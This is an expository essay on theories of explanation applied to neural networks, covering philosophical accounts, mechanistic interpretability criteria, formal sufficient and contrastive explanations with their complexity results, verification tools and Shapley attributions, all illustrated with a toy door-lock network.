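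Philip Kitcher argued in 1981 that we explain by unifying, which means deriving many phenomena from a few reused patterns of argument. He used this to account for why a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain its height. Deriving heights from shadows works only for objects that cast shadows, while deriving them from how objects were built or grew works for other objects too. Eric Barnes objected that Newton's laws let astronomers calculate the planets' past positions from their present ones as easily as their future positions. The two patterns unify equally well, but later positions don't explain earlier ones. Conspiracy theories are also a problem for the definition, because they connect many facts to one hidden cause. Kitcher responded by requiring patterns strict enough that they couldn't accommodate just any fact. A version of his idea in AI is the view that explaining is a form of compression.

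In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question and argued that context supplies much of the question. Context supplies a contrast class, which is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind, and a relevance relation, which determines what could count as an answer. In his example, a man builds a tower to exactly the height at which its shadow will cover a certain terrace at sunset, and in that context the shadow explains the height. Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that if any relevance relation is allowed, anything can explain anything. For example, an astrologer could explain the date of President Kennedy's death by the positions of the stars. The contrast class has held up better, and it makes "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" a different target for explanation from "Why dog?"

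### A definition of mechanistic interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine several of these ideas in one definition. They count an explanation as valid mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. They say other explanations belong to other kinds of research, but don't claim they are useless.

A model-level explanation is about the neural network itself. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. The product people use is a larger system that uses those probabilities to pick the text, and may also search the web, run code or call other models. Requiring explanations to be model-level excludes explanations of that larger system, including those that rely on reading the reasoning a chatbot writes out before it answers. This is a drawback, because people mostly want explanations of what the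 system did. If the behaviour comes from several models working together, an explanation of one of them may be of little use.

An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist in the model. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" fails because there is no aether, even though it describes a chain of causes. The condition also excludes useful fictions, such as idealisations that help people predict a network's behaviour but correspond to nothing inside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite as an example work that uses a hypothetical quantity, the "efficiency" of a circuit, to explain how networks learn.

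A causal-mechanistic explanation traces a continuous chain from cause to effect. This excludes mere correlations, such as the one between ice cream sales and shark attacks. It also excludes explanations by purpose ("the heart is there to pump blood") and explanations that cite only a law ("the rod got longer because metals expand when heated"). A mechanistic explanation of the rod's expansion is that heat makes its atoms vibrate harder, which pushes them further apart on average. By the same standard, "this unit is there to detect edges" would count as an explanation only if it came with a description of how the unit detects them.

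A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the physicist David Deutsch's example of the seasons. "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it" is compatible with any weather. The Greek myth that winter comes when the goddess Demeter misses her daughter predicts that winter arrives everywhere at once, which is false because Australia has summer during the northern winter. For a neural network, requiring falsifiability would exclude a label such as "this neuron responds to abstract ideas" unless somebody specifies which inputs would count against it.

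The copy of the weights passes all four conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same point about what they call the straightforward explanation, the complete record of a network's calculation on one input. This record is about the model, refers only to real parts, has no gaps and makes exact predictions. They conclude that it is a valid explanation but a bad one, and they use a separate set of standards, the explanatory virtues, to identify its faults.

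### Which parts of a network are real

The ontic condition requires some way of telling which parts are real. Weights and activations obviously exist, but researchers usually want to talk about features, which can't be observed directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use Hilary Putnam's argument that scientific theories' success at predicting new things would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true. For features, they adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. An activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and the activation can misrepresent the property.

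The unit h meets all three conditions for the property "there is a second credential". We can tell from its value whether there is one. If we fix h at 0, visitors who should get in no longer do. If we set h to 1 for somebody with only a card, the door opens, as it would if that person had typed a valid code.

Williams and colleagues list three open problems and argue that each depends partly on unsettled concepts. One is how to break a network into parts. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. With a larger dictionary, one feature splits into several finer ones, and researchers have no agreed way to decide which dictionary is correct. Some researchers see this as a failure to find the true features, while Williams and colleagues take the pluralist view that there need not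 be one true set.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue, by contrast, that each network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its learned structures. This is hard to believe, at least without an extra rule for choosing between explanations, because researchers have counted many incompatible explanations in very small networks.

The second problem is what features are, and what makes a vector represent cats rather than, say, cat-shaped things. The third is how to detect deception from a model's internals. To do this, researchers need to decide what lying is and whether models have the mental states it requires. On the usual view, liars say something they believe is false, so a detector that responds to every false statement would also catch honest mistakes.

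### From an experiment to a mechanism

Even with a definition of mechanism, researchers can easily claim more than an experiment supports. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses six principles to set out the steps from an experimental result to a claim about a mechanism. It draws on cases where neuroscientists made the same mistakes earlier.

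Principle 0 is that every finding depends on how the researcher measured it. For example, a component can appear more or less important depending on how the experimenter corrupts the input and scores the damage. Principle 1 is to treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, neuroscientists could still read information about a task from the population of neurons after excluding those that individually responded to the task, so looking only for selective neurons would have missed most of the information.

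Principle 2 separates information present in a network from information the network uses. In human vision, researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Similarly, in the door network, h contains the difference between one extra credential and two, but the network doesn't use it.

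Principle 3 separates causal relevance from causal role. If we fix h at 0, the door never opens, which shows that h matters. But the door would also stay shut if h were a power supply that had to be on whatever the visitor typed. To tell these apart, we need an experiment for which they predict different results, such as recording h when a visitor has only a card. It will be 0 if h is the computing unit and 1 if h is the power supply. A single intervention can also be misleading in brains. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region, so the sudden disruption came partly from upsetting other circuits. Similarly, if researchers switch off some of a language model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, later components can make up for part of the loss.

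Principle 4 concerns how the roles fit together. Mice that have to wait before making a movement show preparatory activity in both halves of a motor area. When neuroscientists briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended. Each half could therefore maintain the plan for the movement and restore it in the other.

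Finally, principle 5 is to check what stays the same across networks and then reconsider the choice made under principle 1. Studies of language models have found that an algorithm can persist through training while the components that carry it out change. In that case, it is better to explain the algorithm than to list the components.

The principles make it easier to see what a paper has and hasn't established. But Hu and colleagues don't specify how large an effect must be for a component to count as relevant, or how many networks must share an algorithm for it to count as stable, so two careful researchers could follow every principle and still disagree.

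### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a property an "explanatory virtue" if it makes an explanation more likely to be true, other things being equal. They collect these virtues from several traditions in the philosophy of science and give formulas for most of them. Here x stands for the data that the explanation was built to fit, consisting of observations x₁, x₂ and so on, and P(x | E) is the probability of the data if explanation E is true.

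- Accuracy is P(x | E). Fruitfulness is the same probability for new data.
- Precision is high if E concentrates its predictions on a few possible outcomes, and so rules out the others.
- Co-explanation is log[P(x | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × …)]. It measures how far E links observations together, beyond predicting each one alone. Unification is its average over the data that E leads us to expect.
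- Simplicity can be the number of entities in E, its length in bits, or the length of the shortest program that produces it.
- E is hard to vary if no small edit increases log P(x | E) − k(E), where k(E) is a measure of complexity.

They add consistency, prior plausibility, and whether E appeals to general laws. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness, and being hard to vary the most important.

By these standards, the straightforward explanation is flawed because it compresses nothing and is easy to vary. Small changes to a single weight usually don't change what the network does. In the door network, for example, we can change any one weight from 1 to 1.1 and every output stays the same. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also call the straightforward explanation unfruitful, which is fair if it is a record of one calculation. But a copy of all the weights predicts every new output perfectly, so by their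 formula it is as fruitful as an explanation can be.

The formula for co-explanation can give a vague explanation a higher score than a correct one. Suppose the door opened for two visitors on the same day, one at (1,1,0) and one at (1,0,1). The correct rule gives each opening a probability of 1, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. A vaguer explanation is that the lock has power on half of all days and opens for everybody on those days. Each opening then has a probability of ½, and so do both together, because they depend on the same power. The ratio is ½ ÷ ¼ = 2, which gives 1 bit. Any explanation that predicts every output with certainty will get 0. Since networks are usually deterministic, the formula doesn't seem to capture what people mean when they praise an explanation for tying things together.

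Ayonrinde and Jaburi then rate four methods by how much weight each gives to the virtues. Clustering sorts inputs or activations into groups and treats every member of a group like a typical one. A compact proof turns an explanation into a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy.

| Method | Does well on | Does badly on |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | falsifiability, adjustable simplicity | causal steps, accuracy on complex models |
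| Sparse autoencoders | accuracy, falsifiability, success on new data | being hard to vary |
| Circuits | causal steps, falsifiability, accuracy under interventions | unification, co-explanation, general laws |
| Compact proofs | accuracy, simplicity, precision | not yet known to work on much larger models |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi object that some sparse autoencoder features barely affect the model's output and that researchers often enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason, so parts of the explanation are free to change. They argue that a variant that counts bits instead of active features does better because it gives a principled size for the dictionary. Circuits do poorly on unification because researchers usually study one task at a time and rarely ask how circuits for related tasks fit together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem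 without learning how the species evolved.

The criticisms are specific and mostly convincing, but the ratings are the judgement of two people applying their own rubric. Jaburi has also worked on compact proofs, which received the highest ratings, and Ayonrinde has worked on the bit-counting variant. Having independent raters apply the rubric would be a better test.

### When the virtues disagree

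Thomas Kuhn, who supplied several of the virtues, warned that scientists who share them can still reasonably disagree, because the virtues are imprecise and can conflict. For example, the formula for being hard to vary subtracts complexity from the logarithm of accuracy, so somebody has to decide how many points of complexity to assign to a letter.

Suppose each candidate explanation of the door includes its true error rate. An explanation that is right in seven of the eight rows then assigns its prediction a probability of ⅞ in every row. The scores below use base-2 logarithms.

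| Explanation | Rows right | Score at 2 per letter | At 3 per letter | At 4 per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the door never opens | 5 | −7.6 | −7.6 | −7.6 |
| a | 7 | −6.3 | −7.3 | −8.3 |
| a AND b | 7 | −8.3 | −10.3 | −12.3 |
| a AND (b OR c) | 8 | −6 | −9 | −12 |
| (a AND b) OR (a AND c) | 8 | −8 | −12 | −16 |

With a penalty of 2 points per letter, the correct rule scores best. At 3 points, the best-scoring rule is "the door opens whenever there is a card", and at 4 it is "the door never opens". We can't determine the right penalty from anything about the door. Requiring an explanation to be hard to vary doesn't help much either. At 2 points per letter, removing any one letter from the longest formula makes it worse, so it is also hard to vary, even though a shorter formula works just as well.

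Simplicity is also probably not always a sign of truth. In the door with a spare unit, the simplest account of how the door opens leaves out either h₁ or h₂, although the network uses both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can reply that simplicity counts only when other things are equal, and here they aren't, because the simpler account wrongly predicts what happens when we delete a unit. This is a good reply in cases where someone has done the deletion experiment.

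The virtues still rule out many explanations, including two of the five candidates in the table. The formula "a AND b" is longer than "a" and no more accurate, so it loses however length is weighed against accuracy. The longest formula loses to the correct rule for the same reason, as would any formula with padding. The choice among the other three depends on what somebody wants the explanation for. A receptionist might be content with "the door opens whenever there is a card", but an engineer who has to certify the lock could not be, because that rule is wrong about a thief who has stolen only a card. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this dependence on purpose. They endorse a remark by the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob that people can only interpret a network at some chosen scale of precision, and add that people must also choose how to measure precision.

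## Explanations as sets of inputs that guarantee the output

Researchers in formal explainability explain an output by a set of features whose values guarantee it, whatever values the other features take. Without this guarantee, an explanation can also fit inputs that produce a different output. For example, having a card is not enough to explain why the door opens at (1,1,1), because a visitor at (1,0,0) also has a card and the door stays shut. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) objects to popular explanation methods on these grounds and mentions an explanation that was consistent with both declining a loan and approving it.

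### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Let x be an input and S a set of features. We call S sufficient for the output at x if

f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every input z

where "x on S, z elsewhere" means the input that takes the features in S from x and the others from z. A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if we removed any feature from it. Papers also use the names "abductive explanation" and "prime implicant explanation", as *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes.

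A sufficient reason answers the question "why this output?" People who dislike an output often want to know why they didn't get a different one. For that question, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define contrastive explanations, which we get by exchanging the fixed features and the free ones. We call S a flipping set if

f(z on S, x elsewhere) ≠ f(x) for at least one input z

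A contrastive explanation is a flipping set that contains no smaller flipping set.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that uses machine learning to reject papers. An editor could tell an author that the system rejected the paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, which is a sufficient reason because the system would reject any such paper whatever its content. The editor could also answer the contrastive question by saying that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would be enough to get the paper accepted.

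Both definitions use a set of features to explain a single output, and they differ only in the test a set must pass to count as a correct explanation. For the door at (1,1,1), we can apply both tests to all eight sets of features.

| S | Does fixing S guarantee the output? | Can changing only S flip the output? |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | no | no |
| {a} | no | yes, at (0,1,1) |
| {b} | no | no |
| {c} | no | no |
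| {a,b} | yes | yes |
| {a,c} | yes | yes |
| {b,c} | no | yes, at (1,0,0) |
| {a,b,c} | yes | yes |

The sufficient reasons are {a,b} and {a,c}, since either pair of credentials opens the door. The contrastive explanations are {a} and {b,c}, since removing the card, or removing both the code and the fingerprint, keeps the door shut. At (1,0,0), the door stays shut, and the only sufficient reason is {b,c}. The contrastive explanations there are {b} and {c}, which match the helpful answer "you need a code or a fingerprint as well".

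### Why each kind determines the other

A set is sufficient exactly when the features outside it are not a flipping set, because both statements mean that no change outside the set alters the output. In the table, {a,b} is sufficient, so changing only c can't flip the output.

Every sufficient set contains at least one feature from each contrastive explanation. If it contained none of the features in one of them, those features would all be free to change, and changing them could flip the output. Conversely, if a set contains at least one feature from each contrastive explanation, the features outside it never include a complete contrastive explanation, so changing them cannot flip the output.

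A hitting set of a family of sets is a set that shares an element with every member of the family. The sufficient reasons are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. To hit both {a} and {b,c}, we need a together with b or c, which gives {a,b} and {a,c}. Conversely, the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons. A set of features can flip the output exactly when the features outside it contain no sufficient reason, which means that every sufficient reason shares a feature with the set. The minimal sets that hit both {a,b} and {a,c} are {a} and {b,c}.

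Ignatiev and colleagues derive this duality from a result that Raymond Reiter proved in the 1980s about contradictory sets of statements. In our example, the feature statements "a is 1", "b is 1" and "c is 1" together contradict the claim that the door stays shut. A sufficient reason is a minimal group of feature statements that still contradicts this claim, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal group whose removal ends the contradiction. Computer scientists already had good algorithms for listing both kinds of group, so the researchers could adapt them to list every sufficient reason.

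The duality also helps find the smallest sufficient reason. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), it is often faster to collect contrastive explanations and compute their smallest hitting set than to search for the reason directly.

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) studies classifiers for college admission and calls a decision biased if it is based on protected features. If changing only an applicant's protected features would flip the decision, then by the duality every sufficient reason must contain a protected feature. An auditor who finds one sufficient reason without any has therefore proved that changing only those features would not flip the decision. Finding one that contains a protected feature doesn't prove bias, because another sufficient reason might contain none.

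### Finding a sufficient reason by deletion

A simple algorithm finds one sufficient reason without going through all the subsets.

1. Start with S as the set of all features.
2. Take a feature from S and check whether the rest of S is still sufficient.
3. If it is, remove the feature permanently. Otherwise, keep it permanently.
4. Stop when every feature has had its turn.

For the door at (1,1,1), suppose we try removing the features in the order a, b, c. We keep a, because f(0,1,1) = 0 shows that {b,c} is not sufficient. We remove b, because {a,c} is sufficient. We keep c, because f(1,0,0) = 0 shows that {a} alone is not sufficient. The result is {a,c}. If we try c before b, we get {a,b} instead.

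One pass is enough because removing features from an insufficient set can't make it sufficient. If we had to keep a feature when S was larger, we still have to keep it now. So n features take n checks, even though they have 2ⁿ subsets. We have to make the checks one after another because one removal can rule out another. Starting from all three features, we can remove either b or c, but not both.

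The order can also affect the size of the explanation. For example, a different door might open with a master key, or with a code and a fingerprint together, so that g(a,b,c) = a OR (b AND c). At (1,1,1), trying to remove a first leaves {b,c}, while trying to remove it last leaves {a}. Both are minimal, but only {a} is the smallest. Researchers usually start with the features that seem to matter least. This requires some prior idea of which features matter, even though the explanation is meant to identify them.

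Someone who sees only {a,c} might also conclude that the code had nothing to do with the door opening, when it appears in the other sufficient reason. (A feature that appears in no sufficient reason at all is irrelevant in a stricter sense, and logicians criticise Shapley values, a popular kind of attribution, for sometimes giving such features credit.)

Checking sufficiency requires a verifier, a program that either proves that the output stays the same for all allowed inputs or finds a counterexample. With three binary inputs, it can try every case. For continuous inputs, many verifiers instead calculate the range of values each unit can take, which covers all allowed inputs at once. To check {a,b} in the door network, the verifier lets c be anything from 0 to 1. Then b + c is between 1 and 2, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so h is 1. The output unit's total is therefore 2, which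 is above 1.5, so the door opens for every value of c.

In large networks, the calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones. A range that clears the threshold still proves that the set is sufficient, but if the range straddles the threshold, the set may or may not be sufficient.

### How hard the search is

Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard three questions are for different kinds of model. A perceptron here is a single threshold unit.

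| Question | Perceptron | Decision tree | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most k features flip the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which usually makes the problem manageable. The question about flipping a network's output is NP-complete. We can quickly check a proposed change by running the network, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. Checking sufficiency is the complementary problem. One counterexample disproves sufficiency, but no known method always confirms it quickly. To find a small sufficient set, we have to search through candidate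 sets and solve a sufficiency problem for each, which is what Σ₂ᵖ means. The deletion algorithm avoids this search by finding a set that is minimal but may not be the smallest.

The smallest sufficient reason is easy to find for a perceptron because each feature contributes separately to the total. At any input, we can calculate how far each feature could push the total towards the threshold. We then let features vary, starting with those that could push it least, and stop when varying one more could make the total cross the threshold. The features still fixed form the smallest sufficient reason. This method fails for networks with hidden layers, because the effect of one feature can depend on the others.

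These results fit the common view that linear models and decision trees are easier to interpret than networks, although Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computational complexity is the right measure of interpretability. Marques-Silva points out that even decision trees can give redundant explanations. A tree that always tests the fingerprint, then the code, then the card would use three tests at (1,1,1), where two features are enough to guarantee the output.

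He also warns against concluding that computationally hard problems can't be solved in practice. Programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true routinely handle millions of variables, although that problem is also NP-complete. His point holds for worst-case results in general, but neural networks have so far been much harder to handle.

### Guarantees that hold with high probability

A strict guarantee fails if there is even one exception, so it can require a lot of features. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, relax it. They choose a threshold δ and accept S if

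P(f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on S) ≥ δ

where the features outside S take random values. At (1,1,1), the card alone gives the door a ¾ chance of opening, because only one of the four combinations of b and c keeps it shut. With δ = ¾, the set {a} therefore qualifies. This gives a precise meaning to the answer "mostly because of a".

The relaxed definition gives shorter explanations, but they are harder to compute. Deciding whether a set of at most k features reaches δ is NP^PP-complete for any δ that is at least ½ and less than 1. An algorithm must still search through candidate sets, and for each one it must count how many inputs agree instead of looking for one exception. Sampling can estimate the proportion well enough for most purposes, but it doesn't help with the search. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within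 a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. Returning all d features gives a set at most d times too large, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a much better result than that.

The deletion algorithm also stops being reliable, because fixing another feature can lower the probability. At (1,0,0), the door stays shut. Suppose δ is 0.6 and we try to remove b, then c, then a. Removing b leaves {a,c}, which gives only a ½ chance that the door stays shut, so the algorithm keeps b. Removing c leaves {a,b}, which also gives ½, so it keeps c. Removing a leaves {b,c}, which guarantees that the door stays shut, so it drops a and returns {b,c}. But the empty set already meets the threshold, because the door stays shut for five of the eight inputs, a probability of 0.625.

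*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that this problem disappears if the target is the model's behaviour over many inputs. The paper averages the probability over all inputs instead of requiring it to reach δ at one input. For the door, this average is how often two random visitors who match on S get the same output. Visitors who match on the card do so about 81% of the time. Fixing another feature can lower the probability for a particular visitor, but it never lowers the average, so deletion works again. If the inputs come from a fixed dataset, deletion finds a minimal set in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time. The corresponding problem for one output remains NP-hard for neural networks.

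This difference is remarkable, but it won't help an applicant who wants to know why the model turned her down, because a set of features that determines most decisions may not determine hers.

### The networks that current methods can handle

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) speeds up deletion by running most of the checks on a smaller network. The method merges neurons that behave alike and widens the ranges to cover the resulting error, so a set that is sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original. If a check fails, the method tries the counterexample on the original network. If the counterexample works there too, the feature has to stay. Otherwise, the method splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the check.

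In the worked example, fixing one of three features gives the predicted class a score between 17 and 59 in the merged network, while the rival class scores between 4 and 28. The ranges overlap, so the check is inconclusive. After a split, they narrow to 37–55 and 8–22, which proves the feature is sufficient.

They tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The weight counts below are calculated from the layer sizes they list, and the times are averages per image.

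| Images | Weights | Largest change per pixel | Time on the full network | Time with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 million | 0.01 | 3.5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.2 million | 0.001 | 31 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GTSRB | 0.6 million | 0.01 | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours |

These networks are small compared with even GPT-2, which has more than 100 million weights. The guarantee is also much weaker than for the door, because it covers only tiny changes in the free pixels, whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. The faster methods provide even less. Anchors and SIS look for sufficient sets by sampling, and the sets they produced were actually sufficient for at most 25% of the images. On CIFAR-10, none of the sets SIS produced were sufficient.

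*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) avoids having to choose an order. It encloses the network between linear bounds, so the network behaves rather like a perceptron. Each rival class then has a budget, and freeing a feature uses up part of it. In one example, the budgets are 10 and 20, and three features use up (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3). The method starts by freeing the third feature because it uses the smallest share of its tightest budget. It can then free the first, for a total of (5, 11), but freeing the second as well would bring the first total to 12, over the budget of 10, so the second feature stays in the explanation. After freeing a batch, the method recalculates the bounds on a narrower set of allowed changes and repeats.

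Boumazouza and colleagues compared VeriX+, a leading exact method, with a version that used FAME first. They tested both on four small networks, two of which had only 20 hidden neurons each. The version with FAME was faster on all four, though by only about 1% on one. Its explanations were smaller on three networks and larger on the fourth (333 features against 313), so the paper's claim of consistently smaller explanations isn't quite right.

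The paper also tests FAME on a network trained on CIFAR-10 with two residual blocks, in which some connections skip layers. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor, and its explanations were sufficient but not provably minimal. The paper reports that FAME freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels after the main stage and 241 in the full procedure, but it doesn't reconcile the two figures. Under both, more than half of the image remained in the explanation on average.

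### Causes and what the listener already knows

In 2005 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of explanation that takes account of causes and of the listener. It uses a causal model and a set K of situations that the listener considers possible. A causal model is a list of variables with an equation for how each depends on the others. In Halpern's 2016 version, roughly speaking, the facts X = x explain an output if they meet the following conditions.

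- Setting X to x would produce the output in every situation in K.
- In any situation in K where X = x and the output both hold, at least part of X = x belongs to a cause of the output.
- No smaller part of X = x would do.
- K contains a situation in which X = x and the output both hold.

An explanation is also trivial if the listener already knew that X = x.

Suppose a guard has seen a visitor's card and wants to know why the door opened. K then contains the four situations with a = 1, and "there was a code" is an explanation by itself. A guard who knows nothing about the visitor needs both the card and the code. The causal model can also include internal variables, so the first guard could accept "h was 1", meaning there was a second credential.

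Like Woodward's definition, this one excludes facts that merely accompany an output. A lamp that lights up whenever h is 1 but has no connection to the lock fails the first condition, because switching it on by hand wouldn't open the door.

*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) applies the definition to images. Mothilal and colleagues had already used a simplified form of it to relate existing kinds of explanation. Chockler and Halpern accept that the simplification was helpful but argue that the full definition does more, partly because it lets people restrict the options they consider. In a typical model of an image classifier, no pixel causes another, so the choice of K probably matters more than the causal structure.

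*Explaining Image Classifiers* argues that Halpern's definition can explain absences, such as a classifier's output of "no tumour", which have been difficult for other approaches. If every combination of pixels is possible, guaranteeing "no tumour" may require fixing nearly the whole scan, because a tumour could be in any region left free. But a doctor considers only realistic scans, in which a tumour has some minimum size, so a sparse grid of healthy tissue could be enough to rule one out.

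The drawback is that somebody has to choose K, the knowledge the listener is assumed to have. Two listeners can correctly receive different explanations of the same output, as they do when people explain things to each other. But a company could also shorten an embarrassing explanation by assuming that the listener already knew the rest.

### Impossible inputs, large sets and hidden steps

One objection to sufficient reasons is that they must guarantee the output even for inputs that never occur. An explanation of a loan decision might have to include the applicant's age just to rule out a twelve-year-old with 20 years of employment. Researchers can add constraints that exclude such inputs, as Marques-Silva describes. Suppose the door's keypad works only after a valid card, so that b = 1 never occurs with a = 0. Then {b} becomes a sufficient reason at (1,1,1), because anyone who enters a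 code has already used a valid card.

The shorter explanation can mislead because it combines a fact about the model with a fact about the keypad. Somebody who reads it may conclude that the network ignores the card. Excluding impossible inputs also requires a rule for identifying them, and nobody can write down a rule for which arrays of pixels are realistic photographs. Whether to include impossible inputs should depend on the explanation's purpose. An engineer checking the lock for security would want to include them, because a thief might find a way to bypass the keypad.

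Another objection is that the sets are too large to read. With a limit of 100 seconds, Bassan and colleagues' MNIST explanations still averaged 204 of the 784 pixels. People can take in 200 pixels at a glance if they form a recognisable shape. However, the size also depends on the largest allowed change, which someone has to choose. In a separate test, the average explanation grew from 59 pixels to 219 as the largest allowed change rose from 0.007 to 0.012. If the allowed change is small enough, no pixel matters and the explanation is empty.

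This also makes the pictures easy to misread. Bassan and colleagues show a traffic sign whose red border is not part of the explanation, and comment that the border doesn't seem to be very important. But they guarantee only that slight changes to the border won't affect the output as long as the pixels in the explanation stay fixed. A larger change, such as painting the border blue, might well change the output.

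Finally, sufficient reasons do not show how a network computes its output. The door network, the version with a spare unit, and a network that checks the card twice all have the same sufficient reasons, because they compute the same function. This helps an applicant who wants to know which facts decided her case, since the explanation stays the same if an engineer rebuilds the network without changing its behaviour. An engineer who wants to repair the network needs a different candidate class. Some researchers have applied the same kind of guarantee to a network's components to obtain provable circuits.

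## Explanations as scores for each input

At (1,1,1), the door's sufficient reasons are {a,b} and {a,c}. The card is in both, so it seems to matter more than the code, but we can't tell from the sets how much more. An attribution is meant to measure this by giving each input a number. There are no known correct values to check these numbers against, so researchers often define the right attribution by axioms. They list properties that any reasonable division of credit should have, then prove that exactly one rule has all of them.

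### The Shapley axioms

The best-known rule comes from game theory. In a cooperative game, v(S) is the amount that a set S of players can earn without the others, and Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how all the players together should divide their earnings. To explain a model's output, researchers treat the input features as the players, and v(S) becomes the model's output when only the features in S are "present". *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) sets out four axioms for the scores:

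- Efficiency: the scores add up to what all the players earn. (If v(∅) isn't zero, we subtract it first.)
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every set containing neither of them get the same score.
- Linearity: if we add two games together, each player's score is the sum of that player's scores in the two games, and if we multiply a game by a constant, we multiply the scores by it too.
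- Null player: a player who never changes what any set earns gets 0.

The only rule that satisfies all four is the Shapley value. For n players, the score of player i is

φᵢ = the sum, over all sets S without i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The players arrive one at a time in a random order, and each player's score is the average change in v when that player arrives.

Suppose we treat an absent credential at the door as 0. Then v is 1 for {a,b}, {a,c} and {a,b,c}, and 0 for every other set. In four of the six possible orders, the card (a) isn't first and the door opens when it arrives, so a gets 4/6 = 2/3. The code (b) opens the door only in the order a, b, c, so b gets 1/6. By the same reasoning, c also gets 1/6.

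The door example also shows why no other rule satisfies the axioms. Let u_T be the game whose value is 1 if every member of T is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside T are null players, so they get 0. The members of T are symmetric and their scores add up to 1, so each gets 1/|T|. The door's game is u_{a,b} + u_{a,c} − u_{a,b,c}, where the last term prevents double counting when all three are present. By linearity, a must get ½ + ½ − ⅓ = ⅔, and b must get ½ − ⅓ = ⅙. The general proof works the same way, because every game with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of these simple games.

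### The same axioms with different games

The axioms don't specify what it means for a feature to be absent. The popular tool SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, approximates Shapley values for a game based on averages. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) defines the most common version, which keeps the features in S at their actual values and averages the model's output over the others. If every credential is equally likely to be present or absent, we get the following games at (1,1,1).

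| Inputs present | v if absent inputs are 0 | v if we average over absent inputs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3/8 |
| a | 0 | 3/4 |
| b | 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1/2 |
| a, b | 1 | 1 |
| a, c | 1 | 1 |
| b, c | 0 | 1/2 |
| a, b, c | 1 | 1 |

In the averaging game, the formula gives

φₐ = ⅓(¾ − ⅜) + ⅙(1 − ½) + ⅙(1 − ½) + ⅓(1 − ½) = 11/24

and b and c get 1/12 each. The total is 5/8, which is how far the output of 1 exceeds the average of 3/8. The card is now worth 5.5 times as much as the code, when it was worth 4 times as much in the first game. We could also compare this visitor with one who has only a card, by setting absent inputs to their values at (1,0,0). The card then gets 0, and the code and the fingerprint get ½ each.

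All three lists satisfy all four axioms, so the axioms determine how to divide the credit in a game but not which game to use. The scores from the first game explain why the door opened for this visitor and not for someone with nothing. The second game compares her with an average visitor, and the third with someone who has only a card. The choice of game plays the same role as the contrast class in van Fraassen's account of why-questions.

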